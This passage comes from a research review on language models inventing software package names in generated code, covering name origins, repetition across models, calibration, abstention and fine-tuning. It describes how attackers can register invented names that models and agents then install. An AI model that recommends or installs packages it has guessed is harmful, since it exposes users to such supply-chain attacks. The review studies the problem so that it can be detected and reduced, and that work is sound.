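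Counts of occurrences in code are closest to what the theory requires, but they can also be wrong. Jain and colleagues acknowledge some noise in their counts. They counted functions by name, so two AWS services with a function of the same name could share a count, which could put a little-used function in the high-frequency band. A search for the package name `requests` would also find the ordinary English word unless it covered only import lines and lists of dependencies.

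The definition of "rare" also varies. CloudAPIBench uses fixed limits of 10 and 100 occurrences. *Tail-aware N-version Machine Learning Models for Reliable API Recommendation* (2026) instead suggests ranking functions by use, then treating the most used functions that together make up half of all uses as common and the rest as the long tail. Under this definition, a function in a large collection of code could occur thousands of times and still belong to the tail.

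Comparisons between programming languages are the least precise. Zheng and colleagues cite figures for The Stack, an earlier version of the same code collection, which had roughly 40 gigabytes of Rust, 190 of Python and 480 of JavaScript. The small models in Djire and colleagues' study had higher rates in Rust than in the other two languages, but nearly equal rates in Python and JavaScript, even though the collection held two and a half times as much JavaScript as Python.

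The result for Rust also depends on the kind of average. Krishna and colleagues used language popularity as a rough guide to the amount of training data. In their study, Rust had the highest mean rate, raised by a few models with very high Rust rates, but Python had the highest median. Languages also differ in registry size, naming rules and how programs refer to packages, so comparing a handful of them cannot isolate the effect of frequency.

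### The missing test for packages

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of research on rare knowledge, describes failures on such knowledge as persistent and still poorly characterised. Invented packages are an example. Researchers have published hundreds of thousands of model answers and large open collections of code, but no known study has combined them to test whether rarer packages lead to more inventions.

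Much of the necessary material is available. A researcher could start with prompts based on package descriptions, where the intended package is known, and count how often each package appears in The Stack v2. They could also count how often it appears next to an explanation of its purpose, because the link between task and name may matter more than the name alone. The prompts would need to cover obscure packages as well as the 5,000 most downloaded, without revealing their names.

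The StarCoder2 models would suit the test because their code training data is open. The researcher could compare packages of similar age and with similarly predictable names, and record whether each answer used the intended package, another suitable one, an unsuitable one or an invented one. If rarity mainly leads models to choose familiar packages, the share of answers using unsuitable packages would rise as the intended package became rarer, while the share using invented ones might barely change.

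## Which names get invented

Few invented package names are simple misspellings of real ones. Some combine parts of two real names, some belong to packages in another programming language, and others are the real names of commands or modules. A model often repeats an invented name when it gets the same prompt again. Different models also invent some of the same names. In 2026, five leading models all invented the same 104 names, which made up 42 percent of their invented references.

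### Types of invented name

No known study has sorted one set of invented names by origin, so the counts below come from different samples. The types also overlap, since a blend of two Python names may be the name of a real npm package.

| Type | Count | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| One or two characters from a real name | 10,263 (13.4%) | 76,489 distinct Python names, Spracklen and colleagues |
| Ten or more characters from any real name | 15,457 (20.2%) | Same |
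| Name of a real npm package | 6,705 (8.7%) | Same |
| Name of a real package in one of eight other registries | 663 (0.9%) | Same |
| Package deleted from PyPI | 133 (0.2%) | Same |
| Module treated as a package | 45.5% | Names flagged as invented in Rust, Zheng and colleagues |
| Blend of two real names | No count | |
| Command or informal name used as a package name | No count | |

npm is so large that many plausible names exist there by chance, so the 8.7 percent doesn't necessarily mean that models confuse Python with JavaScript. The invented Python names matched 37 times as many npm packages as Rust packages (6,705 against 181). npm was 20 times the size of Rust's registry by Krishna and colleagues' counts, or about 30 times using Spracklen and colleagues' higher figure for npm. Size therefore explains most of the gap, and confusion between the two languages may explain the rest. None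 of the names matched a Go package, which is unsurprising because Go package names are web addresses.

Zheng and colleagues examined invented Rust names that occurred more than ten times, excluding modules, and judged that 38.9 percent came from another language or from a platform such as Windows or Android. This figure is not comparable with the 8.7 percent, because a name could count without being a package in any other registry.

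### What edit distance can and cannot show

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into another. Spracklen and colleagues measured the distance from each invented Python name to the nearest real one. Zheng and colleagues did the same for Rust, again leaving out modules.

| Edits to the nearest real name | Python, share of distinct names | Rust, share of occurrences |
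|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13.4% | 40.8% |
| 3–5 | 37.9% | 45.7% |
| 6–9 | 28.4% | 11.2% |
| 10 or more | 20.2% | 2.4% |

Spracklen and colleagues conclude that most invented Python names are not typing errors, and the figures support this. The researchers also suggest that names ten or more edits from a real one probably share no theme with it, but edit distance cannot show this because it measures differences in spelling, not meaning.

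Two names can be closely related even when they are many edits apart. The invented name `react-codeshift` consists entirely of parts of `react-codemod` and `jscodeshift`, but it is five edits from the first and six from the second. Adding `python-` to the front of a real name takes seven edits. The import name `cv2` is 11 edits from `opencv-python`, the package that provides it.

An invented name can also be a short edit distance from a real one by coincidence. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) found that npm had nearly 8,000 packages with three-letter names, out of 17,576 possible combinations. Each combination differs from 75 others by one letter, so almost any three-letter name is one edit from a real package.

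Longer names have the same problem at an edit distance of two. Churilov found that 81 of the 104 names shared by all five models were within two edits of a registered package, but he considers this uninformative because PyPI and npm together hold about five million names. He used a distance of one instead, which matched 54 of the 104. That number is also hard to interpret without a baseline, such as how often random combinations of common name parts are within one edit of a real package.

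The real package with the most similar name may also be unrelated to the one the user needed, so matching an invented name to a real package requires looking at the task as well as the spelling.

### Patterns in Rust and Go

In the table, invented names in Rust seem much closer to real ones than those in Python. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to Rust's more standardised naming. However, the Python study counts each name once, while the Rust study counts every occurrence, so a few common names that closely resemble real ones can greatly affect the Rust figures. In Churilov's shared set, names one edit from a real package make up 52 percent of distinct names but 58 percent of mentions.

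In about a third of the Rust cases, the invented name lacks a hyphen that the nearest real name has. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models run words together where Rust packages normally separate them with hyphens, but an extraction error could produce the same pattern. Rust type names, such as `HashMap`, also run words together, and they often appear before `::`, as package names do. If the extraction program treated a type as a package and put its name in lower case, the result would look like a package name without its hyphen. All four examples in the paper match the lowercase names of common Rust types.

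Among the Rust names within three edits of a real one, 60 percent shared a beginning with it and 70 percent shared an ending. This is weak evidence that models build on real names, because long names that differ by only three characters usually share a beginning or an ending anyway.

Haque and colleagues found that most invented Go package names start with a real host, such as `github.com` or `golang.org`, followed by a path that does not exist. More than half of the `github.com` addresses the models generated did not respond. The models seem to have learned where developers publish Go packages, but not which repositories exist there.

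Some of these names may not be inventions. Haque and colleagues break down the names for one model, the 1.5B version of Qwen with 4-bit weights. On Stack Overflow prompts, nearly three in ten of the names they counted as invented were file paths. A Go install command can take the path of a program on the user's computer, so some of those commands could have been valid.

### How `react-codeshift` spread

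One invented name can become common in public code, as `react-codeshift` did. Eriksen traced the name to a single update, on 17 October 2025, to a public GitHub repository of instructions for AI agents. At least two of the model-written files in that update, which apparently no human had reviewed, contained commands for agents to run `react-codeshift`. The commands included paths to scripts inside the nonexistent package, laid out as in a real tool of this kind.

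By January 2026, 237 repositories contained the name. About 100 of them were copies of the original with the file in the same place. One user had copied the file into more than 30 repositories, others had reorganised it, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. The 237 repositories therefore repeat one error and do not show that models invented the name 237 times.

After Eriksen registered the name, the package had about 74 downloads on the first day, then one to four a day for the next five days. He attributes the first day's downloads to automated copying and security scans, which usually stop after that, and the later ones to agents following the instructions. Download counts don't show who downloaded the package, so some downloads may have come from people who copied the command.

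These copies could also enter the training data of later models, although removing duplicates would reduce their number. A later model could then write `react-codeshift` because the name appeared many times in its training data, whereas the first model apparently combined two other names.

### Wrong names already in public text

Documentation for real software can also contain wrong package names. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes running `npx mikro-orm-esm`, a command from the instructions for the database tool MikroORM. The command failed because npm had no package called `mikro-orm-esm`.

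Such errors are easy to miss because a package and the command it provides can have different names. If the package is already installed, `npx` finds the command locally. Otherwise, it looks on npm for a package with the same name as the command. An instruction can therefore work for the person who wrote it but fail for a reader, or install a stranger's code if somebody has registered that name.

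Eriksen searched npm and GitHub for commands of this kind, and his company registered 128 of the missing names. They drew 121,539 downloads between July 2025 and January 2026, of which three names accounted for 79 percent:

| Command | Package that provides it | GitHub search results | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| `openapi-generator-cli` | `@openapitools/openapi-generator-cli` | 650 | 48,356 |
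| `cucumber-js` | `@cucumber/cucumber` | 856 | 32,110 |
| `depcruise` | `dependency-cruiser` | 836 | 15,637 |

The totals include 60 to 100 automated downloads for each release of a package, but the three largest figures are far above that level.

The invented package `huggingface-cli` is an error of the same type. A model trained on text that contains such a mistake could repeat the wrong name without combining anything. Eriksen did not test whether models suggest the names he found. His results show only that public text contains many wrong names that models could learn.

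### Whether the same name comes back

To test whether invented names were one-off errors, Spracklen and colleagues chose 500 Python prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each ten more times, using GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B. Of the original invented names, 43 percent returned in all ten repeats and 39 percent in none. Only 3 percent returned exactly once, and the other 15 percent returned two to nine times. All four models showed the same split.

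The next table shows why the names that returned every time are unlikely to be random sampling errors. It assumes that a given name has the same chance of appearing in each answer.

| Chance that one answer contains the name | Chance that all ten do | Chance that none do |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost 0 | 60% |
| 33% | 0.002% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | Almost 0 |

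A name with a 50 percent chance of appearing in any one answer would return in all ten repeats only about once in 1,000 trials. The 43 percent of invented names that returned every time must therefore be mostly ones that the model includes in nearly every answer to that prompt. This also explains why settings that block unlikely tokens did not reduce the error rate. Many of the names that never returned were probably unlikely choices that came up once by chance.

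The 43 percent covers only names that appeared in the first run, and names with a high probability were more likely to appear there. The test also repeated each prompt word for word, and a developer who phrases the request differently may get another answer.

Raj and Sahu's results show that the failure often recurs, but not whether the invented name stays the same. When their system rejected an answer from Llama 3.1 8B, it had the model retry at a higher temperature, which solved the problem in 28 of 114 cases. The system then gave most of the remaining prompts to Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model in the same family, which failed on 71 of 85. Many of these prompts were designed to provoke invented names, and the system probably rejected some correct code, so failures may recur less often on ordinary requests.

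### Names shared between models

In the 2024 survey, 81 percent of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models. Spracklen and colleagues were surprised that this held even for models in the same family, which presumably had similar training data.

Churilov tested five models in 2026 and found considerable overlap in the package names they invented. He compared each pair of models using Jaccard similarity, the number of names that both invented divided by the number that at least one invented. The values ranged from 0.17 to 0.34 and averaged 0.22. At that average, two models with equally long lists would share about 36 percent of their invented names.

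The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because the 81 percent counts each name once, however often it appears. Churilov's five models invented 2,282 distinct names. All five models invented 104 of these, less than 5 percent, but those 104 appeared about 26 times each, compared with 1.7 times for the others. So most names can be specific to one or a few models even though a small shared group accounts for much of what developers see. Churilov doesn't report how many names came from a single model, so it is unclear whether models agree more than they did in 2024.

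Even the invented names that models repeat appear less often in generated code than the names of popular packages. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found 47 invented names among the 403 Python modules that five models used. Each invented name occurred fewer than 50 times, while some real names occurred in hundreds of code samples.

When several models produce the same name, it may also be because the name is correct. Churilov removed 26 correct imports from his list of shared names. They had made up 21 percent of the list's Python entries, whereas correct imports made up only 2.3 percent of all his Python candidates. Models are more likely to produce the same name if it is used correctly in all their training data, so correct names miscounted as invented tend to be concentrated among the shared names.

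The remaining 104 names may still include some correct imports, because Churilov's correction for import names covered only Python. Four of the shared JavaScript names, including `@ember/service`, are valid imports in programs that use Ember, a web application framework. These four account for 148 of the 209 mentions of shared JavaScript names, and many of those 148 could come from correct code.

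Zheng and colleagues' results in Rust have the same weakness. The average Jaccard similarity between models was 0.44 for modules that the study counted as invented packages and 0.16 for all other invented names. Models may overlap more on modules because they make the same mistake, or because they all use Rust's standard modules correctly.

An attacker cannot use every shared name. When Churilov submitted his original list of 127 names for review, PyPI's security team and a security company found that outsiders could register 53 of them. The Ember names were not among the 53 because they begin with `@ember/`, an npm prefix that belongs to the Ember organisation.

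### Copying a wrong name or constructing one

Churilov proposes two reasons why different models invent the same name. They may have trained on the same tutorials and documentation, some of which refer to a package by its module name or an informal name. They may also have learned the same naming conventions and applied them too widely. Both could be true, and his data cannot separate them.

Churilov gives the Ember names as an example of the second cause, because `@ember/service` has the form of an npm package name. But that exact text also appears in ordinary Ember code, so a model could have copied it. `react-codeshift` is a better example of a constructed name, because Eriksen traced every copy he found to a single batch of model-written files.

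The two most similar models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, come from different companies. They shared 344 of the 1,005 names that either invented. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from the same company, but their similarity was only 0.18, one of the lowest values. If two models from the same company have more training data in common than models from different companies, shared data alone does not explain which models agree.

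The prompts could be a third cause. All five models answered the same questions, and some questions contain an incomplete package name that every model could copy. One, for example, asks for a Flask rate limiter "using the 'limiter' library". Checking whether each shared name appears in the prompt would show how often such copying happens.

For the other names, a researcher could search text from before the models' training cutoffs. Finding the exact wrong name in many documents would suggest that the models copied it. If only its parts were common, the models must have constructed it. The search should exclude later text because models now add their own inventions to it. A GitHub search in January 2026 would have found `react-codeshift` in more than 200 repositories, falsely suggesting that models had learned it from people.

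Researchers could also test naming conventions directly by describing a fictional company and its product to several models, then asking each to install the company's Python library. No training document could contain the library's name, so if the models agreed on one, they must have constructed it from the prompt and the naming patterns they had learned.

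## Does the model know when it is guessing?

A code model can tell to some extent when it is guessing. Models tend to give lower probabilities to the function names they get wrong, and three of four models tested in 2024 could pick out most invented package names when asked about them directly. But ordinary answers seldom include a warning, and many models write code that uses a false package name when the prompt contains one.

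A model's doubt can appear in the probabilities of the tokens in a package name, in its reply to a question such as "Is this a real package?", or in a caveat it adds unprompted. These signals can disagree. In the earlier example, `react-codeshift` had a probability of only 0.33, but a user would have seen a command with no sign of doubt. If the user had asked, the same model might have replied that the package did not exist.

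### Measuring calibration

A single answer is either right or wrong, so measuring calibration takes many answers. Researchers group the answers by confidence and calculate the share that are correct in each group. A reliability curve plots that share against the group's average confidence. For a perfectly calibrated model, the curve is a diagonal line. Where a model is overconfident, the curve falls below that line.

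Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = the sum, over all groups, of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model suggests 100 packages and gives a confidence for each:

| Average confidence | Names | Real packages | Share real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 54 | 90% | 5 points |
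| 75% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 percentage points, or 0.06. The overall averages differ by only 2 points, with 83 percent average confidence and 81 percent of the names real, because the overconfidence in the upper two groups partly cancels the underconfidence in the lowest.

A well-calibrated model can still invent many names. If this model were perfectly calibrated at the same levels of confidence, 17 of its 100 names would be invented: 3 in the top group, 5 in the middle and 9 at the bottom. Its confidence helps only if somebody acts on it. Leaving out every name with confidence below 80 percent would remove 14 of the 17 invented names, but also 26 real ones.

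A low average calibration error can hide a small group of confident wrong answers. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on 990 answers about common packages but gives ten wrong answers about rare ones, each with 90 percent confidence. Those ten answers add at most 0.9 percentage points to its expected calibration error (ECE). If models fail mostly on rare packages, researchers need to measure calibration separately for those packages.

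The only known study to apply these measures to invented packages tests an external detector, not the language model's own confidence. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) describes a program that extracts the imports from Python code, looks them up on PyPI and estimates the probability that each is invented. The program flagged 225 answers with an average confidence of about 97 percent, and 95.6 percent of the flags were correct, giving an ECE of 0.016.

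Another version of the detector also flagged packages that existed but were new and listed no author, with 30 percent confidence. All ten extra flags counted as errors because the packages were on PyPI, and these errors raised the ECE to 0.029. A low ECE is unsurprising, since the detector and the answer key both relied on PyPI lookups.

Another weakness of ECE is that a detector can get a perfect score without being able to tell good answers from bad. Of the 1,734 answers in the study, 244 (14 percent) contained an invented import, so a detector that gave every answer a 14 percent chance of containing one would have an ECE of zero over the whole set. For this reason Hillah and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for invented, 0 for real), where lower is better. Their detector scored 0.022, while one that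 always predicted 14 percent would score 0.121.

### Token probabilities

The best evidence on token probabilities in code comes from CloudAPIBench, the test of common and rare cloud functions. Jain and colleagues defined a model's confidence in a function call as the lowest probability of any token in the function's name. They used the minimum rather than the average because one doubtful token can make the whole name wrong. If a name's four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.40, 0.98 and 0.95, the average is 0.82, but the minimum is 0.40.

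They left out the function's arguments, where a low probability may only mean that several values would work equally well.

Across a range of models, calls made with higher confidence were more often valid. Jain and colleagues conclude that the models are well calibrated on this task and that low confidence can identify likely errors in advance. They used confidence to decide when to show documentation to a model. For StarCoder2-3B, a confidence cutoff between 0.7 and 0.8 gave the best balance between helping with rare functions and avoiding disruption to correct answers about common ones.

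The final version of the check flagged a call if the model's confidence in it was below 0.8 or if the function was not in an index of AWS and Azure functions. The table compares how often the check flagged a call with how often the model failed.

| Model | Common functions: failed | Common: flagged | Rare functions: failed | Rare: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.3% | 3.4% | 61.4% | 50.6% |
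| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 9.8% | 20.5% | 65.2% | 59.6% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 12.2% | 21.0% | 87.6% | 74.2% |

The check flagged calls to rare functions much more often than calls to common ones. But GPT-4o failed on 164 of the 267 rare functions and the check flagged only 135 calls, so it missed at least 29 failures. In those cases GPT-4o wrote the name of a real function with high confidence and still made an invalid call. Wrong arguments could explain many of these failures, since the check did not cover arguments. The check also raised many false alarms with DeepSeekCoder-33B, where at least half of the flagged calls to common functions were valid.

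Token probabilities are probably less useful for packages than for CloudAPIBench tasks, which each have one correct function, because several packages may suit an ordinary programming task. To download a web page in Python, a model could use `requests`, `httpx` or `urllib3`. If it gives each a probability of about a third, its confidence in whichever it writes will be low even though all three are real. The probability of a name measures how likely the model is to write it at that point, not how likely the package is to exist.

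A model can also assign a high probability to an invented name, which is why many invented names return every time it gets the same prompt. No known study has published a reliability curve for the token probabilities of package names, so it is unclear how many invented names a confidence cutoff would catch.

### Asking about a name

"No" is an ordinary reply to the question of whether a package exists, but it is not an ordinary thing to write in an import line or an install command.

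Spracklen and colleagues randomly sampled real and invented package names from the models' output and asked four models, "Is [package name] a valid Python package?" They tested each model on names from its own answers and from other models' answers. In the results below, precision is the share of the names a model put in a category that belonged there, and recall is the share of the names belonging in a category that the model put there.

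| Model | Own names: precision | Own names: recall | Other models' names: precision | Other models' names: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek correctly classified more than 75 percent of the package names they had generated as valid or invalid. CodeLlama was the worst at this because it classified most names as valid, whether or not they were. It also had one of the highest rates of invented packages.

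Spracklen and colleagues take the results as a sign that models implicitly understand their own errors. The comparison with other models' names supports a simpler explanation, because GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better on names it had not written and the other differences are small. The models may just know many package names, or recognise which names look established, without special insight into their own guesses.

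The real names in the test may also have been easy to recognize. Models mostly recommend well-known packages, so a model could score well by accepting famous names and rejecting everything else. A harder test would mix invented names with real packages that few people use.

Even 89 percent accuracy can produce many false warnings, because most of the names a good model writes are real. Suppose GPT-4 Turbo checks 1,000 of its own package references, of which 36 are invented, in line with its measured rate for Python. If it correctly classifies 89 percent of the invented names and 89 percent of the real ones, it will catch 32 of the invented names but also reject 106 of the 964 real ones, so more than three quarters of its warnings will be false.

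### When the prompt contains a false name

The wrong name can also come from the user, who may have misremembered a package or copied the name from another model's answer. Krishna and colleagues call these induced errors. They test whether a model will contradict the user, as well as whether it recognises the name.

Small models seldom detect when they are guessing. Djire and colleagues collected 1,000 Python package names and 1,000 JavaScript package names that language models had invented during coding tasks. They put each name into an instruction to install and use the package, and reused the names for Ruby and Rust. The table compares the mention-level rates for four of the eight models with their rates on ordinary prompts.

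| Model | Python: ordinary | Python: false name | JavaScript: ordinary | JavaScript: false name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 12.4% | 65.6% | 7.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.1% | 77.2% | 14.6% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 71.4% | 24.5% | 80.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 35.1% | 71.6% | 40.4% | 65.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the largest increase as 45 percentage points, but its tables contain larger ones, including a 74-point rise for Gemma in JavaScript. Averaged over the four languages, the increase ranged from about 21 points for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to 58 for Gemma 3 4B. Mistral and Gemma had the lowest rates on ordinary prompts but were among the models whose rates rose most.

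Mistral 7B made 1,361 references to invented packages in Rust and 992 in JavaScript, so the counts do not fully support Djire and colleagues' description of Rust as the language most resistant to these prompts. The model accepted false names in both languages. Its rate of invented packages was lower in Rust, at 46.6 percent, because it named nearly twice as many packages there, including more real ones.

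Larger models also accept false names, though some do so less often. Hillah and colleagues tested six models on 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems that use well-known libraries, and on 100 prompts that named a niche or invented library. One such prompt asked for clustering code "using a library called pyzenith". The table shows how many of each model's answers contained an import that did not exist on PyPI.

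| Model | BigCodeBench (189 tasks) | Niche or invented library named (100 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 36 |
| Codestral 22B | 0 | 42 |
| Code Llama 7B | 0 | 45 |
| Mistral Large | 0 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 51 |

The zeros are striking, especially for Code Llama 7B, which invented 26 percent of its Python package references in the 2024 survey. That survey asked models to name packages for a wide range of tasks. BigCodeBench tasks call for popular libraries, and Hillah and colleagues counted only the packages that the programs imported. Code Llama invented no packages in the later test because it had little occasion to guess, not because it had become reliable.

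Some of the libraries in the prompts were real, so the right-hand column does not show how often each model rejected a false name. One of them, `pyzenith`, had been on PyPI since December 2025, and all six models imported it. Hillah and colleagues say it appeared after the end of the models' training data. If so, the models copied the name from the prompt, and nothing in their training data could have shown that the package existed.

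Raj and Sahu report that Llama 3.1 8B refused 6 of 10 prompts that directly named fake packages, and suggest that recent training in following instructions provides some defence. With only ten prompts, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to almost 90 percent. The defence is not reliable, because in tests by Djire and colleagues the same model invented 71 percent of its Python package references when the prompt contained a false name.

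### Abstaining on made-up and obscure items

Outside programming, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that models tended to abstain when asked about fabricated items but gave wrong answers about real, obscure ones instead of admitting ignorance. The test used 350 short factual questions. For artworks and research papers, the same question templates were used for both kinds of item. Half the items were fabricated, and the rest were real but obscure, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations.

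Fan and colleagues suggest that a fabricated item usually has no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure real one has a few. Those traces may be enough for the model to attempt an answer but too few for it to answer correctly.

At first sight the package results contradict this, because models accept made-up packages readily. Several differences could account for it:

- A question about a fabricated painting asks for facts that the model would have to make up. A request to use a fabricated package already contains the name, and the model only has to copy it.
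- The false names in the study by Djire and colleagues came from other models. They are plausible by construction and consist of parts that occur in many real names, so they may resemble obscure items more than fabricated ones.
- New packages appear every day. A model that does not recognise a name cannot conclude that the package is missing, whereas a user who names a library has probably seen it somewhere.
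- Djire and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Fan and colleagues tested much larger ones.

Model size cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V3.2, a very large model, accepted all 22 false package names for JavaScript and Rust in tests by Dasu and colleagues. No known study has tested how much the form of the request matters by putting the same invented package into both a question ("What does this package do?") and an instruction ("Use this package to do X").

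Fan and colleagues found that models also abstain far more often on short questions than in long, open-ended answers. Programs are more like the long answers, and some requests also specify how many names to give. The coding part of HalluHard uses Krishna and colleagues' format, with questions such as one asking for five Scala libraries that implement a particular protocol. A model that can recall only three suitable libraries has to give a short list or make up the rest.

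Without web search, 25.7 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's answers in these coding conversations contained at least one hallucination, as did 32.2 percent of answers from GPT-5.2 with reasoning. These rates count invented functions and arguments as well as packages. Errors in function calls were more common than errors in imports or install commands.

Reasoning sometimes makes a model more likely to abstain. On the short questions, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often with reasoning, especially on obscure items, but DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. Fan and colleagues also cite *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025), which found that reasoning reduced abstention. The effect seems to depend on how each company trains its model to reason.

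### Signals of familiarity inside a model

A model that abstains on fabricated items must have some way of telling them from real ones. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied language models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler patterns. It found patterns that indicate whether the model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about.

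Ferrando and colleagues showed that these patterns causally affect whether a chat model refuses to answer. The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, the version before training for conversation, so the researchers suggest that chat training uses a recognition mechanism that pretraining had already produced. The patterns also disrupt later parts of the network that normally carry facts about the entity to the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer.

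This may explain why models guess about obscure items. If the model does not recognise a name at all, it refuses to answer. If the name is famous, the model recognises it and can recall the facts. A half-familiar name could produce enough recognition to prevent a refusal even though the model cannot recall the facts it needs, and the model would then guess.

Package names may be especially prone to false recognition because they combine common parts. For example, `react-codeshift` could seem familiar to a model that had never seen its two halves together. This is speculation, since Ferrando and colleagues did not report results for packages. Researchers could test it by comparing the recognition patterns for well-known packages, obscure packages, invented names with familiar parts, and random strings. If the explanation is right, the patterns for invented names should be closer to those for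 real packages than to those for random strings.

Other research estimates a model's confidence with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) trained a probe on a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 Coder, using programs written by GPT-4o, to estimate whether code was correct. It then applied the probe to 1,200 examples from HaluBench, a set of hallucinations in ordinary text. The probe still detected some of the hallucinations, but its calibration was much weaker than on code.

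The result suggests that errors in code and errors in prose produce partly similar patterns inside a model. It also shows that a confidence measure calibrated on one kind of error needs checking before it is used on another. A probe trained on faulty programs might be poor at detecting invented package names, because a program can be correct except that it imports a package that does not exist.

### Why a model might guess anyway

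Kalai and colleagues point to grading as a reason why a model may guess even when it has some information about its own uncertainty. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30 percent chance of being right, a guess earns an average of 0.3 points and abstaining earns none. Guessing is the better strategy under this scoring, however small the chance of being right.

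A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points and p is the chance of being right, then:

expected score from guessing = p − (1 − p) × L

Guessing pays only when this is above zero, which means when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at p = 30% | Guess only if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3 | 0% |
| 1 point | −0.4 | 50% |
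| 3 points | −1.8 | 75% |
| 9 points | −6.0 | 90% |

Programming tests usually run the model's code and check the results. A program that imports a nonexistent package fails, but so does an answer with no program. Trying a doubtful name therefore can't lower the score, and it occasionally works. The same is true in training if companies reward models this way. Fan and colleagues cite Song and colleagues (2025), who warn that reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions.

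The incentive to guess cannot explain why models often abstain on questions about fabricated paintings, because without a penalty for wrong answers, the best strategy is to answer every question. Models evidently learn some caution from other parts of their training, and the recognition signals may determine which questions they apply it to.

Penalizing errors in grading would help only if the model's confidence indicated which package names were real. CodeLlama classified most package names as valid, so it would have little basis for choosing which ones to withhold. A model might respond to the penalty by refusing more often, whether or not the names it would have given were real. In Churilov's tests, GPT-5.4-mini refused far more prompts than DeepSeek V3.2 but invented a similar share of its package references.

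The right penalty is also hard to set for packages. An invented name usually causes only a failed installation, but it could do far more harm if an attacker has registered it. A model without access to the registry cannot distinguish these cases, so it would have to be cautious enough for the worse one.

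## Changing the model: fine-tuning, unlearning and editing

Further training can reduce how often a model invents packages. The largest published reductions are between 80 and 90 percent, but mostly on prompts similar to the training prompts. One early method also halved a model's score on a coding test. These methods change the model's weights, so the model doesn't need access to the package registry when it answers.

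### Fine-tuning on filtered answers

Spracklen and colleagues built their training data from the package lists that models gave in their 2024 survey. They filtered out the invented packages and kept 560,000 examples, each pairing a program or task with a list of real packages. They then fine-tuned two models on these examples and measured the models' coding ability with HumanEval.

| Model | Invented packages: before | After | HumanEval: before | After |
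|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.14% | 2.66% | 51.4% | 25.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.28% | 10.27% | 19.6% | 16.4% |

DeepSeek Coder's rate of invented packages fell below GPT-4 Turbo's, but the model then solved only 25.3 percent of programming problems, half as many as before. Spracklen and colleagues point out that this is close to Mistral 7B's 26.1 percent, but Mistral is a general-purpose model, and people choose DeepSeek Coder for its programming ability.

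The training data probably explains much of this loss. The examples taught the models to reply with a list of package names, and none taught them to write a program. In the PackMonitor study, Liu and colleagues tested the released fine-tuned models and found that they often did not follow instructions about answer format. DeepSeek's HumanEval score fell from 72.6 to 45.7 percent in this test, about the same loss as in the original test. CodeLlama's fell from 18.3 to 4.3 percent, a much larger loss than Spracklen and colleagues had measured.

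### Registry knowledge or familiar names

A fine-tuned model could invent fewer packages because it has learned more of the names in the registry, or because it now recommends familiar packages whatever the task. The training data could have had both effects. Each model in the survey produced only 38,400 package lists per language, so the 560,000 examples probably combined lists from several models, and DeepSeek could have learned real names from the other models' lists. But the packages that many models recommend would also appear most often in the combined lists, so training would reinforce those recommendations most.

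Three measurements before and after fine-tuning would help to separate these explanations:

| Measurement | If the model learned the registry | If it narrowed to familiar names |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different real packages it names | Stays the same or rises | Falls |
| Tasks whose best package is rare | More answers name that package | More answers name a common but unsuitable one |
| Telling rare real names from invented ones | Improves | Hardly changes |

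Spracklen and colleagues report only the rate of invented packages and the HumanEval score. They also don't mention a separate set of test prompts, so the models may have memorised suitable answers to some of the test questions.

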